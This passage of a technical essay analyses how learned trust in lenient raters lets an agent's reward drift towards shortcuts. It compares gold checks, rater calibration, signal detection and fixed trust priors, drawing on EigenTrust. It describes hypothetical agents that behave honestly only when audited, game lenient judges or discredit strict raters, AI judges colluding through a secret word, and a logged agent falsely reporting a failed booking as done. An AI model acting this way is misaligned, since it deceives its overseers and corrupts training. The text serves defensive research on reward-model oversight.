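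AI judges may also recognise gold items from training if the items or their answers are public. The policy must not recognise them either. If it could tell when a gold check was available, it might work honestly then and take shortcuts the rest of the time. The raters' leniency towards shortcuts would then never appear in an audit.

### When the gold answers are wrong

People also make mistakes when they write gold answers. *SemStyle* (2018), a paper on image captions, required workers to answer at least 70% of the gold questions correctly. Workers consistently missed a few of these questions, so the researchers revised or removed them. The researchers also added new gold questions where all three annotators had agreed on the answer.

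Both steps make sense for captions, where a question that nearly everyone misses may well be faulty, but they would be risky for detecting shared leniency. If most raters approve the same shortcut, they consistently miss the gold items that expose it, and dropping those items removes the evidence of their leniency. Adding answers the raters agree on brings their shared bias into the gold set.

Random errors in the gold labels do less damage than lenient labels. If 10% of the supposedly bad items are really good, the careful rater appears to accept 26% of bad items instead of 20%, and the lenient rater about 82% instead of 80%, so the two are still easy to tell apart. Lenient labels count a careful rater's correct rejections as mistakes. In a balanced set, the lenient rater scores higher once more than 35% of the bad items are labeled good, assuming the raters accept those items as often as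 other bad ones.

Liu and colleagues advise choosing gold items whose answers are nearly certain. They use a reward model to find pairs where it strongly prefers one answer, and suggest that experts then check the selection. On most of the datasets they examined, the model agreed with the human label on over 90% of the pairs it was most confident about. However, a model that shares the raters' leniency could be confidently wrong about a shortcut. Items with nearly certain answers also tend to be easy, and a selectively lenient rater may go wrong only on hard ones.

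Developers cannot check the answers to some questions. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) give the example of a weather AI whose developers can measure temperature and rainfall but not sunshine. They prove that no training method that relies only on feedback about the agent's behaviour can guarantee an honest agent, even if all the feedback during training is correct. The agent may learn to give answers its evaluators would accept, which earn the same reward as honest answers wherever the evaluators are right. Even if gold checks made the feedback on temperature perfectly accurate, the agent might still tell the developers whatever they would believe about sunshine.

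## Telling a reliable rater from a lenient one

Gold checks measure how far a rater's scores are from the correct ones, but some errors matter more than others. Epistemic Source Alignment lowers trust in a rater who adds two points to every score, even though this does no harm, and it can favour a consistent, lenient AI judge over careful people whose scores vary. To avoid this, a team has to split each rater's error into parts and decide which of them should affect trust.

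### Offset, slope and noise

A simple model treats a rater's score as a straight-line function of the output's true quality *q*:

$$r^{(m)}=o_m+s_m\,q+\epsilon_m$$

The offset *o* is what the rater adds to every score. The slope *s* is how much the score rises when quality rises by one point, and *ε* is noise with standard deviation *σ*. Uniform leniency is a high offset, while discrimination is the slope relative to the noise, *s*/*σ*. In the earlier coding example, the working program had a true quality of 8 and the shortcut 3. A line through each rater's two scores gives:

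| Rater | Working program | Shortcut | Offset | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 8 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Uniformly lenient | 10 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Weakly discriminating | 6 | 5 | 4.4 | 0.2 |
| Selectively lenient | 8 | 9 | 9.6 | −0.2 |

A team that knows a rater's offset and slope can subtract the offset from the rater's score and divide the result by the slope, which gives an estimate of *q* with a noise variance of *σ*²/*s*². The least noisy average of several such estimates weights each rater in proportion to *s*²/*σ*², so the offset has no effect on trust. If *σ* is 1 for every rater, the accurate and the uniformly lenient rater get equal weight, and the weakly discriminating one gets a twenty-fifth as much. But if the weakly discriminating rater's *σ* were only 0.2, its scores would be as informative as the accurate rater's, because its low noise would make up for its narrow range of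 marks.

The team can estimate the line by regressing the rater's scores on the correct scores of the gold programs. With 25 gold programs, about half of them shortcuts, and a noise of 1, the slope has a standard error of about 0.08, which is easily small enough to distinguish a slope of 1 from one of 0.2.

Like a single trust value, though, a single line can't describe a selectively lenient rater. If the gold items are all honest programs, such a rater may get the same line as the accurate one. The team would need a separate offset for each shortcut it knows about.

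### Severity in educational testing

Educational testing has a similar problem, because an essay's mark depends partly on who reads it. The many-facet Rasch model, which Linacre introduced in 1989, estimates the severity of each examiner and the quality of each essay together. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) applies it to people and language models that score summaries from 1 to 5 on several dimensions:

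$$\log\frac{P(\text{score}=c+1)}{P(\text{score}=c)}=\theta_i-\rho_r-\delta_d-\tau_c$$

Here *θ* is the quality of the summary, *ρ* is the rater's severity, *δ* is how hard it is to score well on that dimension, and *τ* is how hard it is to get from score *c* to the next one. Severity is therefore a lenient offset with its sign reversed. Suppose a rater of severity 0 is equally likely to give a summary a 3 or a 4. When choosing between those two scores, a rater of severity −1 gives the 4 about 73% of the time, and a rater of severity 1 gives it about 27% of the time.

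The model can show that one rater is more lenient than another, but not that the whole panel is too lenient. If every rater's severity and every summary's quality rose by 1, the predicted scores would stay the same.

The standard model also allows raters to differ only in severity, so it doesn't measure discrimination. According to *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026), newer versions relax most of these restrictions but usually still assume that a rater is equally severe on everything they rate, and that the order in which they rate it doesn't affect their severity. Selective leniency violates the first assumption, and a rater who becomes more lenient over time violates the second.

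*Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) dealt with two of these problems when comparing language models with people. Nine models rated how hateful social media comments were by answering ten questions about each. Sachdeva and Boudol fixed the comments' scores and the questions' difficulty at values estimated from human ratings, which put the models' severity on the human scale. They also added terms for how each model responded to particular questions and to comments about particular groups, and found that the models differed from people in both. A similar term could measure a rater's leniency towards one shortcut.

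Severity in that study means reluctance to call a comment hateful, so a "severe" rater is lenient towards the comment's author. Across a wider set of 33 models, the more capable ones tended to be more severe (correlation 0.52). Replacing an AI judge with a stronger model may therefore also change how lenient the judging is.

### When raters score different work

Suppose one rater gives a hundred programs an average score of 7, and another gives a hundred different programs an average of 5. The first rater may be two points more lenient, or the first set of programs may be two points better. The scores fit both explanations equally well, and collecting more in the same way wouldn't help, because making a rater two points more lenient has the same effect on the scores as making every program that rater sees two points better.

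The raters could score some of the same programs, and the difference between their average scores on those programs would estimate the difference in their offsets. Assigning programs to raters at random also works but takes more ratings. If the standard deviation is 2.5 for program quality and 1 for each rater's noise, about 14 shared programs measure the difference in offsets as precisely as a hundred random programs for each rater. Neither method is available when users rate only their own conversations.

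### Calibrating raters for a reward model

*PEBS* uses a reward model's prediction as a substitute for true quality, so it can compare people who rated different answers. It fits a line for each rater *j*:

$$s_{ji}=\alpha_j\,\hat r(x_{ji})+\beta_j+\epsilon_{ji}$$

Here *s* is the person's score for an answer, *r̂* is the reward model's prediction, *α* is the slope and *β* the offset. A line based on a few ratings is unreliable, so PEBS pulls each person's slope and offset towards the average for all raters. The person's own estimate gets the weight

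$$\omega_j=\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+V_j}$$

where *τ*² is the true variance between raters and *V* is the sampling variance of that person's estimate. For example, if offsets have a standard deviation of 10 points and the noise in a single score is 20, a person's own offset gets a weight of 0.5 after four ratings and 0.8 after sixteen.

The main test used 1,394 people from PRISM, a dataset in which people score language models' answers from 0 to 100. With one line for everyone, the typical error in predicting a new score was 25.52 points. It fell to 23.73 with a separate line for each person and to 23.33 with the full method, a total reduction of 8.58%. Adjusting only the offsets reduced the error by 7.46%, and adjusting only the slopes reduced it by 0.74%. The differences PEBS could correct were therefore mostly in how generously people scored.

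On PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful prompts are, the full method reduced the error by 9.66%, but adjusting either part alone increased it. The method needs at least five ratings per person, because with about three it did worse than a single line fitted to everyone. The correction also failed for some reward models, more than doubling the prediction error when Llama-3-8B and Yi-1.5-34B were trained to score the coherence of answers.

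PEBS corrects for leniency but doesn't measure whether a rater can tell good answers from bad. The correction left accuracy on pairs of answers at 68.34%, because adjusting scores along a line with a positive slope doesn't change which answer scores higher. A rater's slope measures agreement with the reward model, so if the model overrates long answers, a rater who does too gets a steeper slope. To use PEBS for trust, a team would have to replace the reward model's predictions with gold scores and estimate each rater's noise separately.

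### Raters who only accept or reject

For raters who give only a yes or no, signal detection theory separates ability from willingness to say yes. It assumes that each item gives the rater an impression of its quality, which varies from item to item with a standard deviation of 1 and is higher on average for good items. The rater accepts an item if the impression is above a threshold. If the rater accepts a share *H* of good items and *F* of bad ones, then

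$$d'=z(H)-z(F),\qquad c=-\tfrac12\,[z(H)+z(F)]$$

The function *z* converts a proportion into standard deviations on the normal curve, so *z*(0.5) is 0 and *z*(0.8) is 0.84. The sensitivity *d′* is the distance between the rater's average impressions of good and bad items. The threshold *c* is 0 if it lies halfway between them, and negative if the rater is lenient. The first two rows below are for the careful and lenient raters from the gold-check example, and the last two come from AI judges.

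| Rater | Accepts good items | Accepts bad items | Sensitivity | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 0 |
| Lenient | 98% | 80% | 1.21 | −1.45 |
| Typical judge of program feedback | 96% | 75% | 1.08 | −1.21 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 on checklists | 99.9% | 10.4% | about 4.3 | about −0.9 |

The lenient rater is somewhat less able than the careful one and far more permissive. On a balanced gold set, moving its threshold to the midpoint would raise its accuracy from 59% to about 73%. The careful rater's accuracy is 80%, so most of the gap between them comes from leniency.

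The third row uses the limits that Jain and colleagues reported for most of their judges. The fourth comes from Zhu (2026), *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 judged which of ten required points appeared in each of several specially constructed answers. It was very good at telling present points from absent ones, but almost all its mistakes were false acceptances. Its sensitivity is approximate because it wrongly rejected only about one point.

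Two judges with similar accuracy can make opposite mistakes. *Judging the Judges* (2024) models a judge as either giving the correct verdict or falling back on a habit of saying "correct" with some probability. Under this model, two older judges, Llama2-70B and JudgeLM-7B, gave the correct verdict 66% and 68% of the time. In the remaining cases, Llama2-70B said "correct" 99% of the time and JudgeLM-7B 19%.

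A single trust weight is also too simple for such raters. The lenient rater accepts good items only about 1.2 times as often as bad ones, so its approval is weak evidence. But it rejects bad items ten times as often as good ones, compared with four times for the careful rater, so an agent should trust the lenient rater's rejections more. Dawid and Skene's method can weigh approvals and rejections differently because it estimates separate error rates for good and bad items.

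Making a lenient judge stricter may also change its sensitivity, which is how well it tells right from wrong answers. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) tested three language models on factual questions in 168,000 trials. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, shifted the threshold but also increased sensitivity.

### Which mistake costs more

*Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (Quinn, Dylan and colleagues, 2026) argues that it is worse for a judge to pass failed work than to fail successful work. Passing failed work may lead developers to release a broken agent, whereas the opposite mistake only means they have to try again.

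Quinn and colleagues used a small language model as a judge, which read records of an agent's work and decided whether the task had succeeded. In one record, the booking system returned an error because the payment didn't add up, but the agent told the customer that the booking had gone through. The judge passed this record when it was given generic instructions. Quinn and colleagues had a model repeatedly revise the instructions after seeing which records the judge had got wrong, then tested the final version on new records.

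In a set of 62 customer-service tasks, the judge passed nine of the 52 failures with the generic instructions and six with the revised ones. This is a reduction of a third, a difference of only three records, though Quinn and colleagues say the judge passed failures roughly half as often. The overall difference between the two versions was not statistically significant. On a set of shopping tasks, the judge passed 23 of 47 failures with the generic instructions and 22 with the revised ones.

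With either set of instructions, the judge also recognised only two of the ten successful customer-service tasks. Its sensitivity, where 0 means guessing, was about 0.1 with the original instructions and 0.4 with the revised ones. The rate of false passes alone is not enough to judge a rater, because a rater who rejects everything has a rate of zero. A baseline that rejected everything had the highest accuracy in the comparison, 83.9%, because most of the tasks had failed.

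Signal detection theory also gives the best threshold when one kind of error is worse than the other. If good and bad items are equally common and a false pass is five times as bad as a false fail, the threshold should be ln(5)/*d′* above the midpoint. The careful rater would then accept only about 45% of good items and 4% of bad ones.

In training, a false fail does more harm than a retry because it teaches the policy to avoid good work. In Gupta and Joshi's formula, random false passes and random false fails weaken the training signal equally. But false passes can become more common if the policy learns to trigger them, as it did with the leniency that Egashira and colleagues planted.

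### Why consistency cannot expose a rater who always approves

Teams often check whether raters agree with themselves. If a rater scores the same output twice, the offset, slope and true quality are the same both times, so

$$r_1-r_2=\epsilon_1-\epsilon_2$$

The difference measures only noise. A rater who approves everything has none, so they get a perfect result even though their slope is zero.

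*Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) questions whether annotators' answers reflect genuine preferences. It describes four checks, which test whether people answer consistently at different times, when the wording changes, when the order changes, and across items that involve the same value. These checks can reveal people who have no settled opinion. One person in PRISM rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. But Ghafouri and colleagues note that the checks miss people who misread a criterion the same way every time.

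On PluriHarms, the less consistent annotators rated prompts as less harmful (a correlation of −0.65), and removing them changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Some of this correlation may be a ceiling effect, because a person who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. A person who rated every prompt 0 would be as lenient as possible but would still pass a consistency check.

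Some AI judges are highly consistent but strongly biased. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 AI judges in *Reliability without Validity*. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with themselves almost perfectly (above 0.95 on a scale where 1 is perfect) but strongly favoured answers in one position. Norman and colleagues point out that a judge that always chose the first answer would score perfectly on consistency.

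Statistics that measure whether a judge's verdicts on different checklist points go together have a similar weakness, because they can reflect the range of answers being judged rather than the judge's accuracy. Zhu found that one of them, KR-20, was 0.522 for Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts and 0.523 for the correct verdicts. In simulations with the judge's error rate held constant, changing only the range of answers changed KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68. Zhu recommends reporting how often a judge wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects, which requires gold labels.

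### Tests on the trust weights

A team can also test whether its trust rule responds to leniency. The test with identical answers in the table comes from *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (Usami, Hara and colleagues, 2026), and it examines a rater rather than the trust weights. The other tests are proposals that apparently nobody has tried on learned trust weights in a large model.

| Test | Procedure | Expected result | Blind spot | Origin |
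|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added constant | Add the same amount to all of one rater's logged scores and rerun the trust rule | The rater's weight stays the same | Selective leniency | Proposal |
| Planted approver | Add a simulated rater that gives everything the top score | Its weight falls close to zero | Raters who overrate only some outputs | Proposal |
| Shuffled scores | Add a copy of an accurate rater with its scores randomly reassigned to outputs | Its weight falls close to zero | Raters who are accurate except on shortcuts | Proposal |
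| Two sets of outputs | Estimate weights on the current policy's outputs and on a fixed reference set | The weights agree, apart from chance | Leniency that affects both sets equally | Proposal |
| Regression | Relate changes in weight to mean score, holding gold accuracy fixed | Mean score has no effect | Shortcuts missing from the gold set | Proposal |
| Identical answers | Ask a rater to compare an answer with an exact copy | The rater declares a tie | Raters who always declare a tie | Usami and colleagues |

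The added constant should be small enough that no score exceeds the top of the scale. Under the reward-based rule at a rate of 0.1, adding 0.1 to a rater's scores for 100 rounds multiplies that rater's weight relative to any other's by about 2.7. Epistemic Source Alignment may instead fail by lowering the rater's weight. A rule that standardises each rater's scores passes automatically, but it can still lead the agent to trust a rater who prefers shortcuts.

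Any sound rule should reject the **planted approver**, which is an extreme case. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* gives a similar example, a judge that calls every response correct and so reports perfect performance whatever the true accuracy. If a planted approver joined the three-rater example with a quarter of the weight, the reward-based rule would give it about 68% of the weight after 100 rounds, more than twice C's share. A rule that uses gold checks could also fail this test if almost all the gold items are good. The **shuffled scores** have the same average and spread as an accurate rater's, so any weight they keep must come from something other than accuracy.

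When raters are weighted on two sets of outputs, one who gets much more weight on the current set than on the other may be benefiting from what the policy has learned to do. C benefited in this way in the variant where it gives honest work only 0.40. The rater could also just be better at judging the newer kind of work, so the team would need gold checks on the current outputs to tell the difference. The test would miss the drift in the main example, where the reward-based rule favours C on both sets.

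For the **regression**, the team divides training into periods and fits

$$\Delta\log w_{m,t}=a_t+b\,\bar r_{m,t}+g\,A_{m,t}+\text{error}$$

where *r̄* is the rater's mean score in the period and *A* is its accuracy on gold items. The term *a* is the same for all raters in a period and absorbs the rescaling of the weights. If trust follows accuracy, *b* should be about zero and *g* positive. Under the reward-based rule, *g* is zero and *b* equals the rate times the number of rounds in a period, which is 2.5 for a rate of 0.1 and periods of 25 rounds.

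*b* can be positive without drift. Accuracy measured on a few gold items is noisy, which makes *g* too small. If the more accurate raters also score higher, the regression then attributes part of their advantage to their scores. Three raters would also give too few data points, so a small team would have to combine several training runs.

The test with identical answers can detect a judge that invents preferences, but it doesn't measure how well the judge picks the better of two different answers. In Usami and colleagues' main experiment, two judges compared 102 answers with exact copies and never preferred one over the other, whether their instructions were neutral or strict. When the answers differed, the judges chose the better one 82% and 87% of the time with neutral instructions, but only 59% and 79% with strict ones.

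## Fixed and slowly changing priors on trust

A team can also limit how far its trust rule can move the weights. Before learning starts, the team chooses a trust prior, which is a distribution of trust over the raters, and it then keeps the learned weights near that prior. For example, the prior might give each of three raters a third of the trust. Teams can keep the weights near the prior in several ways, but some of these only slow the drift.

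### Four ways to use a prior

In these formulas, *p* is a rater's share in the prior, *r̄* is the rater's mean score so far and *T* is the number of rounds.

| Device | Weight of rater *m* | Influence of the prior in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty for leaving the prior | $w_m\propto p_m\,e^{\bar r_m/\beta}$ | Lasts |
| Pseudo-counts | $w_m=(\kappa p_m+n_m)/(\kappa+T)$ | Fades |
| Permanent mixture | $w_m=(1-a)\,q_m+a\,p_m$ | Lasts |
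| Small learning rate | $w_m\propto p_m\,e^{\eta T\bar r_m}$ | Fades |

**The penalty** comes from choosing the weights that maximise

$$\sum_m w_m\bar r_m-\beta\sum_m w_m\ln\frac{w_m}{p_m}$$

The second sum is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the weights equal the prior and grows as they move away from it. The number *β* sets how strongly the objective penalizes that movement. *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (2026) solves the same problem for a policy by rewriting the objective as a constant minus *β* times the KL divergence from the formula in the table. That divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when the weights match the formula. *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) studies a version with a finite set of options, rewards between 0 and 1 and a known reference distribution, which is close to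 the case of a few raters. The formula is much older. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), physicists know it as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, and researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it.

*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) interprets this solution as a generalised Bayesian update in which the exponential of the reward replaces the evidence. A trust rule of this form treats a generous mark as evidence that the rater deserves trust. The penalty limits how far generous marks can shift the weights, but doesn't stop them from counting as evidence. If scores lie between 0 and 1, the ratio of two raters' weights can differ from the prior ratio by a factor of at most exp(1/*β*), which is about 7.4 for a *β* of 0.5.

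**A small learning rate** sets no such limit, because the exponent contains the total score instead of the mean, so it keeps growing. In the three-rater example, halving the rate from 0.1 to 0.05 delays the half-and-half policy's reversal from about 58 rounds to about 117.

If a team penalises how far the trust weights move from the last round's weights, rather than from a fixed prior, the penalty acts as a small learning rate. The best new weights are then the old ones times exp(reward/*β*), which is the Hedge rule with a rate of 1/*β*, so trust still drifts towards lenient raters. *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* uses both kinds of penalty. One KL term ties the policy to a fixed reference and is part of the objective, and the other ties it to the previous policy and only controls the size of each update.

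**Pseudo-counts** treat the prior as *κ* imaginary rounds before the real ones. Suppose each real round gives one point of credit to the rater who gave the agent the highest score. Lenient rater C gives the highest score for both honest work and the shortcut, so it gets the point every round. With equal priors, C's weight reaches 8/9 after 5*κ* rounds, and the shortcut then starts to earn more than honest work. A hundred pseudo-counts delay this for 500 rounds, and two hundred for 1,000. PEBS's pull towards the average rater fades in a similar way as a person's ratings accumulate. Letting the prior fade makes sense if the data measure what the team wants to know, but the agent's reward doesn't measure a rater's accuracy.

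**A permanent mixture** reserves a share *a* of the trust for the prior and divides the rest according to the learned weights *q*. If all the learned trust goes to C, an equal prior still leaves A and B with *a*/3 each. Honest work still earns more if *a* is above 1/6. If *a* is 0.2, C can never hold more than about 87% of the trust.

The shape of a penalty also affects how far trust can drift. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) learns a reliability weight for each comparison in its training data and penalises any weight below 1. The penalty stops growing once a weight is low enough, so the method can discard a comparison that the rest of the data strongly contradict. In a trust rule based on reward, a penalty that levelled off like this would stop limiting the drift once it had gone far enough. With the KL penalty, each further cut to a rater's weight adds a larger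 penalty than the last, so the weight of a rater in the prior never reaches zero.

### How strong the penalty must be

As an illustration, the next calculation uses equal priors and the invented scores from the three-rater example. Rater A gives honest work 0.70 and the shortcut 0.20, B gives them 0.60 and 0.30, and C gives them 0.90 and 0.95. The raters' mean scores depend on what the agent does, so the weights do too. A behaviour sustains itself if the weights it leads to give it a higher reward than the other behaviour.

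If the agent does only honest work, the shortcut earns more when

$$0.05\,e^{0.90/\beta}>0.5\,e^{0.70/\beta}+0.3\,e^{0.60/\beta}$$

which happens when *β* is below about 0.081. If the agent takes only shortcuts, the mean scores become 0.95, 0.20 and 0.30, and the shortcut earns more whenever *β* is below about 0.255.

| *β* | C's weight if all work is honest | Better paid | C's weight if all work is shortcuts | Better paid |
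|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 45% | Honest work | 67% | Honest work |
| 0.15 | 71% | Honest work | 98% | Shortcut |
| 0.05 | 98% | Shortcut | Almost 100% | Shortcut |

Only honest work sustains itself when *β* is above 0.255, and only the shortcut does when *β* is below 0.081. Between these values both behaviours sustain themselves, so the result depends on where the agent starts. At a *β* of 0.15, an agent gets more reward from honest work if it takes the shortcut in less than about 38% of its work, and more from the shortcut if it takes it more often than that. These results assume that the weights settle before the policy changes much. The *β* values also depend on the scale of the scores, and would be ten times as large if the raters marked out of 10.

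After *T* rounds at rate *η*, Hedge, the unprotected rule, gives the same weights as a penalty with *β* = 1/(*ηT*). A *β* of 0.081 corresponds to about 123 rounds at a rate of 0.1, which is when Hedge reversed the ranking for an agent that had done only honest work.

#### Adding a prior after the drift has begun

A penalty that would have prevented the drift may fail to undo it. Suppose a team notices that its agent has turned to shortcuts and introduces an equal prior with a *β* of 0.15. If the agent had still been honest, C's weight would have settled at 71% and honest work would have kept earning 0.087 more than the shortcut. Because the agent is already taking shortcuts, C's weight falls only to 98%, and the shortcut still earns 0.042 more than honest work.

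The team could raise *β* above 0.255 until the agent works honestly again and then lower it. At a *β* of 0.3, honest work leads by only about 0.02 while the agent is still cheating, so recovery might be slow. The agent also has to try honest work now and then, or it won't find out that honest work is rewarded more. The team should average only recent scores, because if the averages cover the whole of training, old shortcuts will keep C's weight high after the agent has improved.

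The team could also return the policy to an earlier, honest version. Alternatively, it could compute the mean scores on a frozen set of honest outputs. C's weight at a *β* of 0.15 would then be 71% whatever the agent did, and honest work would immediately receive more reward.

In this example, the result of the permanent mixture doesn't depend on the starting point, because C gets the learned trust whether or not the agent cheats. So giving an equal prior a share above 1/6 works even if the team introduces it late. In the variant where C gives honest work only 0.40, the learned trust goes to A if the agent is honest and to C if it cheats. Both behaviours then sustain themselves unless the prior's share is above about 87%.

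### EigenTrust and its pre-trusted peers

Designers of file-sharing networks faced a related problem in the early 2000s. Anyone could join such a network and send out fake or damaged files, and users needed to know whom to download from. In 2003, Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, proposed to compute one trust value for every member, or peer, as follows:

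1. Each peer counts its good downloads from every other peer, subtracts the bad ones, and replaces any negative result with zero.
2. It divides these numbers by their total, so that each peer has the same amount of trust to give. The matrix *C* contains the results.
3. The network averages the peers' opinions, giving more influence to peers with more trust, and repeats this until the values settle.

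In the last step, a group of malicious peers could vouch only for one another. Trust that reached the group would then never leave it. Kamvar and colleagues prevent this by reserving a permanent share *a* for a few peers whom the designers already trust:

$$\vec t^{\,(k+1)}=(1-a)\,C^{\mathsf T}\,\vec t^{\,(k)}+a\,\vec p$$

Here *t* contains the trust values, and *p* divides the reserved share among the pre-trusted peers. A short calculation shows how much this does. Suppose the colluding group gives all its trust to its own members, while everyone else gives the group a fraction *ε* of theirs. If no pre-trusted peer belongs to the group, its total trust settles at

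$$g=\frac{(1-a)\,\varepsilon}{a+(1-a)\,\varepsilon}$$

With no reserved share, the group ends up with all the trust, however small *ε* is. If *ε* is 1% and the reserved share is 10%, the group gets about 8% of the trust. But if one of three pre-trusted peers secretly belongs to the group, the group's share rises to about 39%. Kamvar and colleagues warn about this case and suggest choosing very few pre-trusted peers, such as the network's designers.

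In the EigenTrust simulations, 40% of peers formed a malicious group and always sent fake files. About 87% of downloads were fake without a reputation system, compared with around 10% under EigenTrust. Some of that 10% came from honest peers, who sent a bad file by mistake 5% of the time. The improvement depended on the pre-trusted peers, because without them, forming a group greatly increased the malicious peers' trust. The pre-trusted peers rarely had the highest trust values, so permanently reserving a share of trust for some peers can keep a malicious group from gaining much trust without making those peers the most trusted.

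Other strategies worked better for the attackers. When 20 malicious peers in a network of 73 sent good files half the time, 28% of download requests returned fake ones. In another strategy, some attackers acted as spies, who sent only good files, earned trust, and passed it on to partners who sent only fake ones. The attackers then had to supply about 400 good files to get 5,000 fake ones downloaded, compared with more than 1,000 when each attacker mixed good and fake files.

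Later work confirmed that the spies were a serious weakness. In 2007, Donato, Paniccia and colleagues, in *New Metrics for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, simulated 100 good peers, five pre-trusted ones and varying numbers of attackers. Under EigenTrust, 39% of downloads were fake when attackers using spies made up a quarter of the peers, and 60% were fake when they made up 70%. Donato and colleagues added a dishonesty score, which rises when a peer vouches for others with bad records. This cut fake downloads to 3% and 2% respectively. It helped little against peers who sent bad files but rated others honestly. When these made up 70% of the peers, fake downloads fell only from 13% to 11%.

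A selectively lenient rater resembles a spy because it earns trust on ordinary work and then approves the agent's shortcut. A reserved share of trust limits the damage only if enough of it belongs to raters who recognize the shortcut.

#### EigenTrust for AI judges

*EigenBench* (Chang, Piff and colleagues, 2025) applies EigenTrust to language models that judge one another's answers against a written set of values. The algorithm starts with equal trust in every judge but gives this prior no permanent weight. This can work well if the judges are competent. When 15 models chose between one another's answers to GPQA science questions without an answer key, their ranking was close to the true one (rank correlation 0.77).

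Chang and colleagues also tested collusion by telling copies of one model to put a secret word in their answers and to prefer any answer that contained it. They added up to five of these copies to a group of three ordinary personas. The colluders' scores rose rapidly as their number grew, although they sometimes preferred answers without the word. Chang and colleagues expect that a more forceful instruction would let the colluders dominate once they were a majority.

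An appendix describes how to reserve a permanent share of trust for people, using the same kind of mixture as EigenTrust. Chang and colleagues tried it with two people and six models, but don't report a test of whether it stops the colluders. The two people disagreed, and the scores without any human share mostly lay between those based on each person's judgements, so reserving trust for one person would often have moved the scores away from the other's.

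### Objections to fixed trust

**A fixed prior protects less well if the team sets it wrongly.** If a team wrongly gives C 60% of the prior and splits the rest equally, it needs a *β* above about 0.42 to rule out the shortcut, instead of the 0.255 needed with an equal prior. If it gives C more than 8/9, no penalty can keep honest work ahead, because the prior favours the shortcut. With only 10% for C, a *β* above about 0.165 is enough. One defence of a fixed prior is that any mistake in it stays the same size, and anyone can inspect the prior before training. An equal prior is a reasonable choice for a team that knows little about its raters, though it fails if most of them share the same leniency.

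**The prior entrenches the incumbents.** Under the penalty, a rater with a prior of zero keeps a weight of zero however good it is, so a newcomer needs some prior weight from the start. Learned trust can also entrench incumbents, and for worse reasons. Kamvar and colleagues simulated 20 honest peers that began with no pre-trusted peers among them and always downloaded from the most trusted peer available. One peer kept gaining trust until it was on course to supply nearly every file it could, and it was a different peer in each run. They avoided this by having peers choose at random in proportion to trust, with a 10% chance of choosing a peer that had no trust yet.

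Reserving a share for newcomers creates another weakness, because an attacker can keep returning under new names. Kamvar and colleagues suggest making identities harder to create. The risk is small for a team that hires its own annotators, but it might matter for a product that learns from anonymous users.

**The prior can't adjust when a rater becomes careless.** Suppose A starts giving everything 0.95. With fixed equal weights, the lead of honest work falls from 0.25 to about 0.08, and nothing corrects the weights. But trust learned from reward would move in the wrong direction. If the agent works honestly under a penalty with a *β* of 0.3, A's new generosity raises its weight from 27% to 46%. This weakness of the prior is therefore a reason to use gold checks.

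**Fixed weights waste information.** *AGORA* (2026) learns trust weights for AI judges from their scores alone. On three datasets, the average correlation between its 14 judges' weights and their agreement with people ranged from 0.65 to 0.82. Equal weights don't reflect these differences. The method also computes a statistic that indicates when learned weights improve on a plain average, so a team could keep the prior unless the statistic indicates an improvement. But AGORA may handle a shared bias poorly, as other methods without an answer key do.

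A single set of weights also doesn't account for differences between tasks. *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) uses models trained in advance to predict how reliable each judge will be on a particular text, then picks the judges with the highest predicted reliability and weights them by it. A team could freeze such a predictor and use it as a prior that varies with the task. However, if the predictor took the agent's answer as input as well as the task, the agent might learn to write answers that get lenient judges picked.

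*Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) examines training on a main reward and an auxiliary one with a smaller fixed weight. In its experiments with GRPO, changing the weights affected when the auxiliary reward took over but not the eventual result. Its calculations show that the largest safe weight depends on the prompt and the policy's starting point, and that for some prompts no positive weight is safe. A prior that gives a lenient rater a small fixed share may therefore protect the agent on most tasks but fail on others.

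### Revising the prior

A team that keeps the same prior forever will eventually be wrong about some of its raters, so it has to revise the prior without letting the drift back in. The easiest revision, periodically replacing the prior with the current weights, is also the most dangerous, because each replacement lets the weights move as far again. If the team starts with equal priors and a *β* of 0.5, which is strong enough to rule out the shortcut, the shortcut still earns more than honest work after the sixth replacement, even if the agent only does honest work. Changing the prior slowly in this way has the same effect as a small learning rate, which slows the drift but doesn't stop it.

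The revision should instead use evidence from outside the loop, such as the raters' results on gold checks. Pseudo-counts are useful here because gold checks do measure accuracy. Old results should lose influence over time, or a long good record will hide a recent decline. For example, a team could test each rater on 20 gold items per revision and halve the weight of all earlier results. If a rater's accuracy dropped from a steady 90% to 50%, the estimate would fall to 70% at the next revision, then to 60% and 55%. With 400 old results kept at full weight, the first revision would lower the estimate only to about 88%.

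The timing of revisions to the prior also matters. If a team revises the prior whenever reward stops rising, an agent that gains from revisions has an incentive to let its reward stall. Revising on a fixed calendar date removes the agent's influence over the timing. Revising after a set number of completed tasks is less safe if the agent controls how quickly it submits work.

Revising the weights only on a schedule delays the response to a rater who suddenly becomes careless. The team could suspend that rater immediately and leave any permanent change until the next revision, but suspensions also change the weights. With equal weights, suspending C raises honest work's lead from 0.25 to 0.40, while suspending A cuts it to 0.125. An agent could therefore benefit from making a strict rater look unreliable, so a suspension needs the same outside evidence as a scheduled revision.

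## Cautious aggregation compared with learned weights

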